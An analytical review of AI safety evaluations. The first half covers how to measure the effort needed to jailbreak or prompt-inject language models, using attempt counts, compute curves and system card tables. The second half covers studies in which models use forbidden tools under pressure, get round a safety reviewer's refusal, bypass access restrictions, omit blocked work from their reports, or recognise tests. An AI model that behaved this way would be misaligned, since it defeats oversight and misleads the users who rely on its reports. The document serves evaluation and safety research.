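Suppose a test allows ten attempts at each forbidden request. A model that complies on the first attempt and a model that complies only on the tenth both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second takes ten times as many attempts to break. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar example to argue that evaluators should follow cryptographers, who rate a system by its work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs to break it. Researchers have not agreed on a unit for the work of attacking a language model, and most count attempts.

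### What repetition does

The earlier example of an attacker who tries 100 phrasings is one case of a general formula. With a chance *p* per attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts. A defence that halves the success rate per attempt roughly doubles that number, so a persistent attacker may need only about 69 more attempts to regain even odds.

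The formula assumes that every task is equally easy to attack, which is rarely true. The table shows three hypothetical sets of tasks, each with an average success rate of 1% on the first attempt.

| Where the 1% comes from | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task has a 1% chance | 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% |
| One task in ten has a 10% chance, the others none | 1% | 6.5% | 10.0% |
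| One task in 100 always falls, the others never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If task *i* has its own chance *p<sub>i</sub>*, the expected share of the *n* tasks that fall within *k* attempts is

1 − (1/*n*) Σ (1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

If each task has a fixed chance of success per attempt and attempts are independent, the average success rate across tasks after k attempts is never higher than 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the average chance per attempt. This is because the attacker succeeds on the easy tasks early and spends further attempts on the hard ones.

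Published results show how large the gap can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for one, ten and 100 attempts on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. Anthropic reports similar figures in its system cards, the documents it publishes with each model describing its abilities and risks. The table below gives prompt injection results from two of these cards, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, which also covers Opus 5.

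| Model and test | Average success per attempt | Attempts | Formula predicts | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, same benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, newer Gray Swan benchmark (July) | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 5, coding (September) | 2.68% | 200 | 99.6% | 67.5% (27 of 40 scenarios) |
| Opus 5, computer use (July) | 0.54% | 200 | 66% | 7% (1 of 14 scenarios) |

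The formula works fairly well for ten attempts on Opus 4.5 and badly for 200 attempts on Opus 5. In the computer-use test, 15 of 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios, where the success rate was about 7.5%. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the result for 200 attempts from the result for one, and has to run the attempts.

Attempts may also depend on one another. An attacker who sends the same text to the same model again will often get the same refusal, so the formula overstates how much the second attempt adds. If the attacker learns from each failure, the formula understates the chance of success. For example, if that chance starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point with each attempt, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 43%, compared with less than 10% if it stays at 1%.

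### Failures that need no attacker

The easiest way to repeat an attack is to resend the same request and hope for a different answer. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (Broadwater, 2026) measured how often this works. The study took about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies, and ran them on GPT-4o and three smaller open models. A shallow test drew three responses per prompt at temperature 0, which removes deliberate randomness from the choice of tokens. A deep test drew 100 responses at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

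In the shallow test, 82% of the combinations of model and prompt produced no failure. In the deep test, many prompts that had looked safe produced failures, and some models switched between refusing and complying with the same request. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after 20 to 50 responses. Models with similar scores on the shallow test differed by up to a factor of two on the deep test.

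Drawing more responses doesn't change how often a model fails, so Broadwater goes too far in concluding that shallow tests systematically underestimate the failure rate. Averaged over many prompts, three responses each should give a fair estimate of the overall rate. However, three responses are too few to reliably show which prompts are unsafe. A prompt that fails 5% of the time will pass all three trials 86% of the time, but will pass 50 in a row only 8% of the time.

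The same arithmetic limits which failure rates a run of clean responses can rule out. A prompt with a 63% failure rate would still produce three clean responses in a row about one time in 20, and a prompt with a 3% failure rate would produce 100 in a row about as often.

The prompts were fixed, and nobody adjusted them to get a harmful answer, so the failure rates are closer to what a provider would see from ordinary heavy use than to what an attacker could achieve.

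### Queries, time, operations and money

Counting attempts works well when every attempt takes about the same effort, but not when one attacker sends ready-made prompts and another uses a minute of computing on each one.

Researchers in image recognition could avoid this problem by limiting how much an attacker may change a picture. *AdversariaLLM* (2025), a software toolkit for testing attacks on language models, points out that text has no natural equivalent of this limit, because a realistic attacker can usually write whatever they like. The toolkit therefore records the number of queries, the elapsed time and the number of floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) for each of its 12 attacks, but not the money spent.

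| Unit | What it is good for | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Effort that a provider can see and limit | Work done between queries |
| Elapsed time | How long a defender has to respond | The number and speed of the attacker's machines |
| Operations | Comparing computation on any hardware | Human skill, access to the model, prices |
| Money | Comparing computation with paid labour | Prices change, and some attackers use stolen accounts |

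Papers define a query differently. *AdversariaLLM* counts each pass through the model as one query, while Ehghaghi and colleagues count one each time the target model responds to a finished prompt. One of their attacks tests 128 candidate changes on the model before each response, so each response takes one query by their definition and well over 100 by *AdversariaLLM*'s.

*AdversariaLLM* also separates the effort of finding an attack from the effort of drawing responses until one is harmful. Some attacks make small random changes to a prompt and send thousands of versions, so nearly all the effort goes into drawing responses. Others take a lot of effort to find one good prompt and then need few responses. The distinction matters because an attacker may find a prompt once and use it against many people. A provider that limits queries per account can slow the first kind of attack, but may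 hardly notice the second if the attacker prepares it on another model.

An attack's success rate can depend on software bugs as well as effort. Correcting errors in how earlier software split text into tokens raised the success rate of one attack by up to 28%, with the same model, requests and attack method. Two studies that report equal effort may therefore report different success rates because one has a bug.

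### The risk-compute curve

Ehghaghi and colleagues measured an attacker's effort in operations and based their scoring of models on that unit. In each trial, an attack produces a prompt, the target model responds, and a second model judges whether the response is harmful. This repeats until a response is judged harmful or the attack reaches the limit of ten queries.

The study estimates that running a model with *N* parameters on *L* tokens takes 2*NL* operations, and reports totals in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations. It covers three families of attack.

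- The template attack wraps the request in one of eight ready-made disguises, chosen at random. Each query costs 2*N<sub>T</sub>L<sub>T</sub>* + 2*N<sub>J</sub>L<sub>J</sub>*, where *T* stands for the target model and *J* for the judge.
- The rewriting attack has another language model revise the prompt after each failure, which adds that model's own 2*NL*.
- The gradient attack needs access to the target's internals. It uses them to adjust a string of tokens at the end of the request, and adds about 131 × 2*N<sub>T</sub>L<sub>S</sub>* operations per query, where *L<sub>S</sub>* is the length of the request and string together.

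For a model with 7 billion parameters and a 100-token input, the adjustment in the gradient attack takes about 183 TFLOPs per query, while generating a 250-token response takes 3.5 TFLOPs.

Let *R*(*λ*) be the share of trials that succeed within *λ* queries, and let *C*(*λ*) be the average computation used per trial up to that point. Plotting *R*(*λ*) against *C*(*λ*) for each *λ* gives the risk-compute curve. It resembles the earlier curves of score against budget, except that the attacker uses the computation.

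Two numbers summarize the curve. The first, compute to 50% risk, is the smallest average computation at which at least half the trials have succeeded, and it is infinite if the attack never reaches 50%. The second, average efficiency, is the area under the curve divided by the total computation, and is meant to express how much risk the attacker gains per unit of computation.

The units in that definition don't match those of the published values. The area is risk multiplied by computation, so dividing it by computation gives an average risk, but the published values are in risk per TFLOP. They seem closer to the final success rate divided by the total computation. For one model that reached a 52% success rate at about 521 TFLOPs, this gives 0.0010 per TFLOP, which matches the published value. The compute needed to reach 50% risk is easier to interpret.

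### Does a larger model cost more to break?

Ehghaghi and colleagues tested ten models with up to 8 billion parameters, using 200 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and repeating each test with ten random seeds. Three of the models were versions of Qwen2.5 that differ mainly in size. The table gives the compute to 50% risk, with the success rate after ten queries in brackets.

| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
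|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 TFLOPs (99%) | 15.5 TFLOPs (99%) | 8.2 TFLOPs (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 TFLOPs (81%) | 33.9 TFLOPs (97%) | 13.4 TFLOPs (98%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 TFLOPs (73%) | 38.9 TFLOPs (97%) | 22.8 TFLOPs (94%) |

The gradient attack takes 20 times as much effort against the largest model as against the smallest, while the template attack takes only 2.8 times as much. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size gives strong protection against high-effort attacks but little against low-effort ones.

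Much of this contrast comes from counting the judge's computation as part of the attacker's effort. The judge has 8 billion parameters. A 320-token response from the 0.5B model, about the longest average length in the study, takes only 0.3 TFLOPs, so the judge accounts for nearly all of the template attack's 8.2 TFLOPs. The judge uses about the same amount of compute however large the target is. Without the judge, the compute per template query would rise about 14-fold between the 0.5B and 7B models, because the target is 14 times as large. Real attackers need some way to recognise a success, but they can often read the response themselves.

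The success rates are better evidence that increasing model size helps more against the gradient attack than against the template attack. As the model grew, the gradient attack's success rate after ten queries fell from 99% to 73%, while the template attack's fell only to 94%.

An attacker can also use less computation by preparing the attack on a small model instead of the large target. The researchers optimised strings on the 0.5B model and tried them on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a commercial model whose internals an attacker can't see. The strings worked on 15% of requests within ten queries, and on only 6% in a second benchmark, JailbreakBench. The success rate rose quickly and then flattened, so more preparation of the same kind would probably have gained little.

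### Safety training can lower the cost

Developers train a model in stages, and the version produced by the last stage is not necessarily the hardest to attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested four successive versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The base version has only learned to continue text. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it on examples of good answers, preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers, and a final stage rewards it for answers that a program can check.

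| Stage | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 59.3 TFLOPs (100%) | 11.2 TFLOPs (100%) | 9.2 TFLOPs (100%) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Never reached 50% (31%) | Never reached 50% (42%) | 52.4 TFLOPs (50%) |
| Preference training | 521.2 TFLOPs (52%) | 79.9 TFLOPs (75%) | 40.9 TFLOPs (67%) |
| Checkable rewards | 503.6 TFLOPs (54%) | 72.4 TFLOPs (79%) | 25.7 TFLOPs (90%) |

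The model was hardest to attack after supervised fine-tuning and became easier to attack again in the later stages. The researchers suggest that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewarding checkable answers weakened refusals, but they did not test these explanations. The last two stages are hard to tell apart under the gradient attack, and their order reverses on JailbreakBench. Under the template attack, the last stage is clearly less robust.

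The success rates alone already show that supervised fine-tuning did better here. The computation figures give a sense of how large the differences are, but the 50% threshold exaggerates some of them. After supervised fine-tuning, the template attack succeeded on almost exactly half the requests, so a slightly lower success rate would have changed the computation it required from 52 TFLOPs to infinity.

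Training aimed specifically at safety also had mixed results. The researchers compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had received extra reinforcement learning for safety.

| Model | Gradient attack | Rewriting attack | Template attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Never reached 50% (36%) | 31.3 TFLOPs (98%) | 21.2 TFLOPs (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B, safety-trained | 189.0 TFLOPs (67%) | 44.8 TFLOPs (75%) | 24.5 TFLOPs (83%) |

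The safety-trained model resisted the rewriting attack better once the attacker had put in more than a little effort. It did only slightly better against templates and much worse against the gradient attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that its safety training used attacks written in ordinary language, while the gradient attack produces strings unlike anything a person would write. That could explain why the training didn't help against the gradient attack, but it is less clear why it made the model worse.

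The average also hides large differences between kinds of harm. Under the template attack, breaking the safety-trained model took about five times as much computation for harassment as for cybercrime. For cybercrime and other illegal activities, the attack increased risk more per unit of computation on the safety-trained model than on the original model.

### How far can these costs be trusted?

The attacks cost very little money. Running the gradient attack on all 200 requests took three to ten hours on one graphics processor, depending on model size. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the slowest case would cost ten cents per request. The template and rewriting attacks took an hour at most, or about one cent per request. Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that a defence can succeed by making attacks too expensive to be worth it, but none of these models is close to being that expensive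 to attack.

They also argue that operations convert into money by a fixed factor that depends on the hardware or contract. That is reasonable for an attacker who rents machines and runs everything on them. But someone attacking a commercial model pays the provider's price per token or a flat subscription, and the provider pays for the computation. Skilled human work also costs money but uses no operations. Measured in operations, the work of the 40 human testers who attacked o1-preview in OpenAI's study would count as almost no effort.

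The study's other limits concern the attacks' query budget and the judge's accuracy. Ten queries is a small budget, so "never reached 50%" means only that the attack did not reach 50% within ten queries. The judge was a small language model that read only the first 1,500 characters of each response. In one published rewriting trial, it recorded a success even though the rewriting had turned the prompt into a harmless question about sharing open-source software. The results on the two benchmarks agree closely, but the benchmarks share some requests and the same judge scored both.

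None of the three attacks was designed to get around a particular defence. Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge that attacks designed to do so would probably have shown the models to be less robust.

### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

A fixed set of attacks takes few resources to run, is easy to repeat and gives every model the same test. But the attacks are older than the defence, so the developer may have trained the model on them or built a filter that recognises them, whereas a real attacker comes later and can adapt to the defence. A high success rate on a fixed set therefore proves that a model is vulnerable, but a low rate shows only that it resists the attacks in that set.

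Ehghaghi and colleagues report that Nasr and colleagues, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), used adaptive attacks to get past 12 recent defences more than 90% of the time, although the original tests of those defences had found failure rates near zero.

Gray Swan's benchmark shows a milder form of the same effect. Participants in public competitions wrote its attacks against particular models, and Gray Swan kept those that also worked on others. Anthropic notes that the models used in the competitions usually do worse on the benchmark than other models, because people tailored the attacks to them. It therefore leaves those models out of its comparison, which makes the comparison fairer but means that the remaining models all face attacks written for other models.

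Anthropic uses a second test that comes closer to an adaptive attacker. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns to attack 40 coding scenarios by practising on earlier Claude models. It then makes 200 attempts per scenario against the newer models without learning further. For the September card, Gray Swan also supplied a stronger version that had trained for longer and on a wider range of attacks. The table gives the share of all attempts that succeeded and, in brackets, the number of scenarios with at least one success. In every case the model reasoned before acting.

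| Model | Older attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% (31 of 40) | 56.87% (38 of 40) | 12.80% (36 of 40) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% (31 of 40) | 86.87% (40 of 40) | 34.09% (39 of 40) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% (27 of 40) | 90.93% (40 of 40) | 18.21% (40 of 40) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% (7 of 40) | 19.47% (36 of 40) | 15.76% (35 of 40) |

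Opus 5 was the second most robust of the four models against the weaker attacker and the least robust against the stronger one. Both tests used the same scenarios and number of attempts, but the stronger attacker had extra training before its first attempt, which a count of attempts leaves out. Anthropic does not say how much computation that training took, so readers can't tell whether an ordinary criminal could do it.

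### How to read a system card

In each cell of that table, the share of attempts that succeeded matters most to someone worried about a single stray attack, while the number of scenarios with at least one success shows what a persistent attacker could achieve. The last column adds probes, which inspect outside material before the model acts on it. Against Opus 5, the probes cut the share of successful attempts from 91% to 18%, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. Slowing the attacker in this way is useful only if someone notices the failed attempts.

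It also matters which model produced the answers. Fable 5.1 has a filter that sends requests that look like hacking to an older model, Opus 4.8. In the older coding test, Opus 4.8 gave 95% of the valid responses listed under Fable 5.1, so the 9.26% attack success rate mostly describes Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 answered 369 requests itself, and none of those attacks succeeded. If those requests were typical, Fable 5.1's true rate would probably be below 1%, but they may not be, because the filter had removed the ones that looked most like hacking.

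This rerouting also makes figures from different cards unsafe to compare. Anthropic reported in July that Shade succeeded on 0.56% of its coding attempts against Opus 5, in 13 scenarios. The September figures for the same model are 2.68% and 27 scenarios. Both figures most likely rose because the September tests included rerouted requests, and Opus 4.8 answered 57% of the requests sent to Opus 5.

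Gray Swan also expanded the benchmark between the July and September tests, from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. For Opus 5, the chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 2.0% in July and 4.8% in September, when the test again included rerouting. In the September card, the figures for Fable 5.1 were 0.1% for one attempt, 0.7% for ten and 1.0% for 15. The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, was at 9.2% for 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards.

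Results also vary with the kind of work the agent does. VentureBeat reported from an earlier card that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate rose to 78.6% after 200 attempts. The later cards use only 14 computer-use scenarios, and 78.6% matches 11 out of 14. With that few scenarios, one more successful attack would raise the result by seven percentage points. When Anthropic published its card for Opus 4.8, VentureBeat noted that other developers did not divide their results by environment, so readers cannot see such differences in them.

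Anthropic considers the Shade tests harsher than real attacks for two reasons. The test attacker practises on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent. A real attacker who tries 200 times is also likely to be noticed. Both points are fair for an attacker with one target.

Someone who sends the same malicious email to a thousand inboxes makes a thousand attempts, but each recipient sees only one. If every attempt had a 0.1% chance of success, one email would succeed on average. But the outcomes are unlikely to be independent, because many recipients may use the same model with the same settings, so the attack could fail everywhere or work on hundreds of people at once.

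## Do models break rules more often when deadlines or resources run short?

In the largest test so far, all 12 models broke rules more often, by 8 to 74 percentage points, once they began receiving messages about deadlines, money or lost resources. It is less clear how much of the increase came from the shortage itself, because the test also blocked the permitted way of doing the job and gave the models many chances to break the rule. OpenAI's newest models break rules much less often in the company's own tests, but their reports have become more likely to omit what blocked their work.

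None of these tests depends on an attacker. They also differ from tests of accuracy under time limits, in which some models stopped reasoning too early because they were asked to hurry, but broke no rules.

### A safe tool that always fails

*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) tested what models would do if they had dangerous abilities. Each scenario gives the model one of 161 jobs in a simulated workplace. The scenarios cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and self-proliferation, which includes an AI system copying itself or acquiring resources without approval.

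The model can complete the task with either a safe tool, which requires information it must first collect with other tools, or a forbidden tool, which requires none. The instructions name the forbidden tool, describe the harm it would cause and warn the model not to use it. In one scenario, the forbidden tool gets access to computer logs by forcing the system to grant the model extra privileges. The tools only simulate these actions, so a model needs no real skill in hacking or chemistry to choose the harmful option.

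The researchers made the safe tool fail every time. Its error messages reported a fault in the system behind the tool, so the model had no reason to keep correcting its request. The model then received messages that applied one of six kinds of pressure. Each kind has five components, and the table shows one component of each.

| Kind of pressure | Mildest level used | Most severe level used |
|---|---|---|
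| Time | Deadline more than six months away | Less than an hour left |
| Money | Revenue down 1–5% | Revenue down more than 95% |
| Loss of resources | 95–99% of processing power left | Less than 1% left |
| Self-preservation | 1–10% risk that the agent will be replaced | 85–99% risk |
| Power | Influence over less than 5% of the organisation | Influence over 99.9% |
| Weaker oversight | 90–99% chance of detecting a risky action | 0.01% chance |

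Each run starts with no pressure, then adds up to 12 increasingly intense messages. The early messages come from automated systems and the later ones from increasingly senior people, up to executives or board members. The model has up to 12 turns at each of the 13 levels, or 156 in all, and keeps the whole history in its context. If it gives up at any level, it receives the next message. The run ends when the model uses the forbidden tool or finishes the last level.

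The table shows the share of scenarios in which each model used the forbidden tool. The last column comes from runs in which the tool had a harmless-sounding name.

| Model | Before any pressure | By the end | By the end, harmless name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 4.9% | 22.9% | 48.5% |
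| OpenAI o3-mini | 15.6% | 33.2% | 50.8% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.9% | 55.4% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.6% | 66.5% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36.5% | 68.0% | 74.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

A low rate before the pressure messages did not guarantee a low rate afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same rate before the messages, but afterwards Gemini's was more than six times Claude's.

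The rate of forbidden tool use also depended on the type of harm. By the end, o4-mini had used the forbidden tool in 4.3% of the biology scenarios and 31.3% of the cybersecurity scenarios. Sehwag and colleagues suggest two explanations that they did not test. Safety training may have covered self-proliferation less thoroughly than older concerns, and extensive training on code may help models find shortcuts in cybersecurity.

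All six kinds of pressure raised the rate of rule-breaking, including promises of power and assurances of weaker oversight, so the effect was not specific to shortages of time or resources. But all six conditions shared the same failing tool and repeated messages, which may account for some of the similarity.

### Breaking a rule the model can state

When Sehwag and colleagues asked the models whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tool, the models answered no in more than 99% of scenarios on average. This finding best separates willingness from ability. The models could state the rule, and the tool supplied the dangerous skill, so neither ignorance nor inability to do harm decided the result.

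The separation is imperfect because a model that answers a direct question correctly can still lose track of the rule during a run of more than 100 turns, which would be a failure of ability.

The researchers also compared misuse with the models' scores on LMArena, a public ranking based on which answers people prefer. The correlation was about 0.10, and they concluded that general capability is largely separate from the tendency to misuse tools. But with only 12 models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6, so the result cannot show whether more capable models are safer.

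The tool's name had a large effect on misuse. In the log-access scenario, the researchers replaced a name that mentioned forced privilege escalation with one that mentioned direct log access. The tool did the same thing, and the instructions still named it and described its harm. Across all scenarios, such changes raised o4-mini's final misuse rate from 15.8% to 59.3%. For the four models with the lowest rates under the original names, renaming the tools increased misuse more than the whole series of pressure messages had. Sehwag and colleagues call this "shallow alignment", meaning that the models rely more on obvious warning words than on the described consequences.

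### More pressure or more chances?

The comparison between the start and end of a run has a serious weakness because the first column counts misuse during one level, while the second counts misuse at any point in 13 levels. Even if pressure had no effect, the total would rise with repetition, as it does for repeated attacks.

If GPT-4o had a constant 4.7% chance of using the forbidden tool at each level, its total after 13 levels would be 1 − 0.953<sup>13</sup>, or 46.5%. The measured total was 46.1%. At a constant rate, misuse would come at level 5.3 on average, counting the level without pressure as zero, and GPT-4o's average was 5.8. Repetition alone could therefore produce an increase of about this size. This does not prove that pressure had no effect on GPT-4o, because the calculation treats every scenario as equally likely to lead to misuse.

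Repetition cannot explain Gemini 2.0 Flash's result. A constant 3.7% chance of misuse each time would give a total of 39%, half the measured 77.8%, and the average misuse came at level 2.3. Something about the first few messages changed the model's behavior. The other ten models had lower totals than a constant rate would give, which would be expected if a few scenarios accounted for much of the misuse, so we can't tell from their totals whether repetition explains their results.

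Sehwag and colleagues point out that misuse often came immediately after a pressure message, in more than 90% of cases for GPT-4o and Qwen 3 8B. Qwen's figure cannot include all its misuse, because about three-quarters of the scenarios in which it used the forbidden tool ended with that misuse before the first pressure message. GPT-4o gave up at 52% of levels, and the next message then restarted the task. A neutral reminder to continue might have had a similar effect. Runs with 12 neutral reminders and the same failing tool would separate the effect of pressure from the effect of being asked again.

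### When the pressure comes from the task

The shortages in that test exist only in the messages, so the model loses no processing power when told that 99% of it has gone. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, distinguish such stated pressure from "agentic pressure", which arises when the permitted route becomes slow, resource-intensive or impossible as the agent works.

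In one example, an agent must get a traveller to Tokyo by 9 a.m. without using air travel. It searches the railway timetables, finds that the fastest train arrives five hours late and confirms that there is no other permitted route. In the urgent version, the agent then decides to book a flight as an exception, while in the version without urgent wording it reaches the same conclusion about the routes but refuses to book one.

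Jiang and Tang first looked for this effect without urgent wording. They extended travel-planning tasks from the usual 10 to 20 steps to more than 50, and in another condition they made the tools unreliable. The agents obeyed fewer constraints in both conditions. Compliance fell more for explicit requirements, such as a budget, than for common-sense ones, such as a sensible order of cities. This shows that compliance can decline without anyone pressing the agent, but it is weak evidence that the agent became less willing to comply, because it may simply have lost track of the budget.

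The main experiment used 1,000 tasks involving travel, websites, software tools and medical advice, and compared each model's behavior under low and high pressure. At each step, an automatic checker calculated the share of applicable rules that the agent obeyed, and the researchers averaged these shares over the run. They measured success separately, and an agent could succeed by breaking a rule or by correctly refusing an impossible task.

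| Model | Rules obeyed, low pressure | Rules obeyed, high pressure | Share of compliance kept | Success, low pressure | Success, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 76% | 13.1% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 72% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 92% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 68% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 77% | 60.9% | 69.0% |

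All five models obeyed fewer rules under high pressure, but only GPT-4o and Llama succeeded more often, and Llama's gain was under two points. Jiang and Tang argue that agents trade safety for success. GPT-4o fits that description, but Gemini 2.5 Pro broke more rules and also succeeded less often.

They also argue that stronger reasoning speeds up the decline. Gemini and GPT-4o did lose the most percentage points, but they started with higher compliance. GPT-4o kept about the same share of its initial compliance as Qwen3-8B, the smallest model, and still obeyed the most rules under high pressure. Asking the models to criticise their own plans before acting increased GPT-4o's loss from 16.6 to 18.0 points but reduced Qwen3-32B's from 13.0 to 12.2. These differences are too small to support a general claim about reasoning.

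The agents' written reasoning gives better evidence that some violations were not accidents. GPT-4o scored each reasoning trace from 0 (a firm refusal) to 5 (an argument that the goal justified breaking the rule), with 2 meaning that the agent broke a rule through confusion or forgetfulness. Qwen3-8B averaged 1.6, Gemini 4.4 and GPT-4o 4.6. GPT-4o's scores agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 92.3% of 300 traces, although it was also grading its own model's reasoning. A written justification shows that the model was aware of the rule, but the justification may not be the real reason the model broke it.

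The high-pressure condition combined urgent wording in the prompt with tasks that conflicted with the rules, so this experiment does not isolate the kind of pressure that Jiang and Tang set out to study. The Tokyo example suggests that wording matters, since the dead end was the same in both versions, but it is only one pair of runs. Their medical examples involve two different situations. Under low pressure, the agent refuses to prescribe an antibiotic for a child with a sore throat. Under high pressure, it overrides a hardware lock to save an isolated patient whose condition is worsening, which many people would consider the right decision.

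A method called pressure isolation was used to test whether pressure caused the loss of compliance. One model call reduces the user's message and the error logs to a neutral summary, and a second call plans the next action from the summary alone. This cut Gemini's loss of compliance from 22.4 to 12.5 points, but GPT-4o's fell only from 16.6 to 14.6. Qwen3-32B's fell from 13.0 to 4.7, but more than two-thirds of that improvement came from worse compliance under low pressure. Urgent language and accumulated errors therefore seem to explain a substantial part of Gemini's violations. Most of GPT-4o's loss remained, either because the summary still conveyed the pressure or because the high-pressure tasks were harder to complete within the rules.

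### Working around an obstacle or keeping quiet about it

These studies used models from 2025 or earlier. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares two newer models in situations where something blocks the agent's work. It does not vary deadlines or resources, so it tests how models respond to obstacles more directly than how they respond to shortages. OpenAI ran the tests in the first three rows at the highest reasoning effort.

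| Conduct | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get round a safety reviewer's refusal | 5% | 0% |
| Worked around a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an improper shortcut on extremely hard hacking tasks | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an improper outcome in workplace tasks | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Same workplace tasks, with rules on when to ask the user | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The safety reviewer in the first row is a second model that checks risky commands in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. In most of its violations there, Sol retried a command much like the one the reviewer had blocked. The restrictions in the second row were mostly low-stakes.

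For the hacking test, OpenAI chose some of the hardest problems in a benchmark called ExploitGym, including some that may be impossible. The model had to break into a target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI planted a second hidden text in the surrounding test equipment, which was easier to reach but outside the assigned task. No instruction forbade this shortcut, so the model had to infer that it was improper. Astra never attacked the planted target, even though it solved the assigned problem only 1.3% of the time. OpenAI warns that this result covers two planted targets in one kind of task and does not show that Astra would respect every limit.

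An agent can also respond to an obstacle by not reporting it. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model needed a search tool that was unavailable, and evaluators checked whether its final message mentioned this. Sol failed to mention it ten times as often as Astra. The test left out the standard instructions that OpenAI uses in its products to discourage such omissions.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November 2026, the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplaces than GPT-6 Astra. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI reports that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions.

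The two results show why a test of how models behave when resources run short needs to check the final report as well as the actions. An agent that cannot open a file might gain access without permission, tell the user about the problem, or finish without the file and say nothing. A test that counts only forbidden actions would score the last two the same, though a user who isn't told about the problem may rely on incomplete work.

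### Would it happen outside the test?

Models may recognise that a scenario is staged. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading over time, and therefore argues that OpenAI is losing ground if scores only stay similar.

A model that suspects it is being tested might behave better than usual, or it might use a dangerous tool because it expects no real harm, so the results could be biased in either direction. Jiang and Tang acknowledge that the stakes in their experiments were hypothetical and call their results a conservative lower bound on the real risk. But hypothetical stakes could also make a model more willing to break a rule, so the results are not necessarily a lower bound.

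Sehwag and colleagues had 54 reviewers from 13 countries check their scenarios for realism and coherence, and removed those flagged as incoherent. But a scenario that seems realistic to a person may still look artificial to a model. Comparing two conditions within the same test gives some protection, because if models recognise the test equally often in both, recognition cannot explain a difference between them. But warnings of near-total ruin may look more artificial than a mild reminder. An openly harmful tool name may also help models recognise the test, in which case the higher rates of rule-breaking with harmless names would be closer to ordinary behaviour.

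OpenAI had Astra redo more than 54,000 ordinary coding tasks that its employees had given to Codex, and found 53% fewer serious problems than with Sol. That is a smaller improvement than the fall from 55.4% to zero in the hacking test. Recognition is one possible reason, but ordinary work may also contain few strong temptations. OpenAI identified the problems by reading the models' reasoning, and it also found that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information, so the true improvement may be smaller still.

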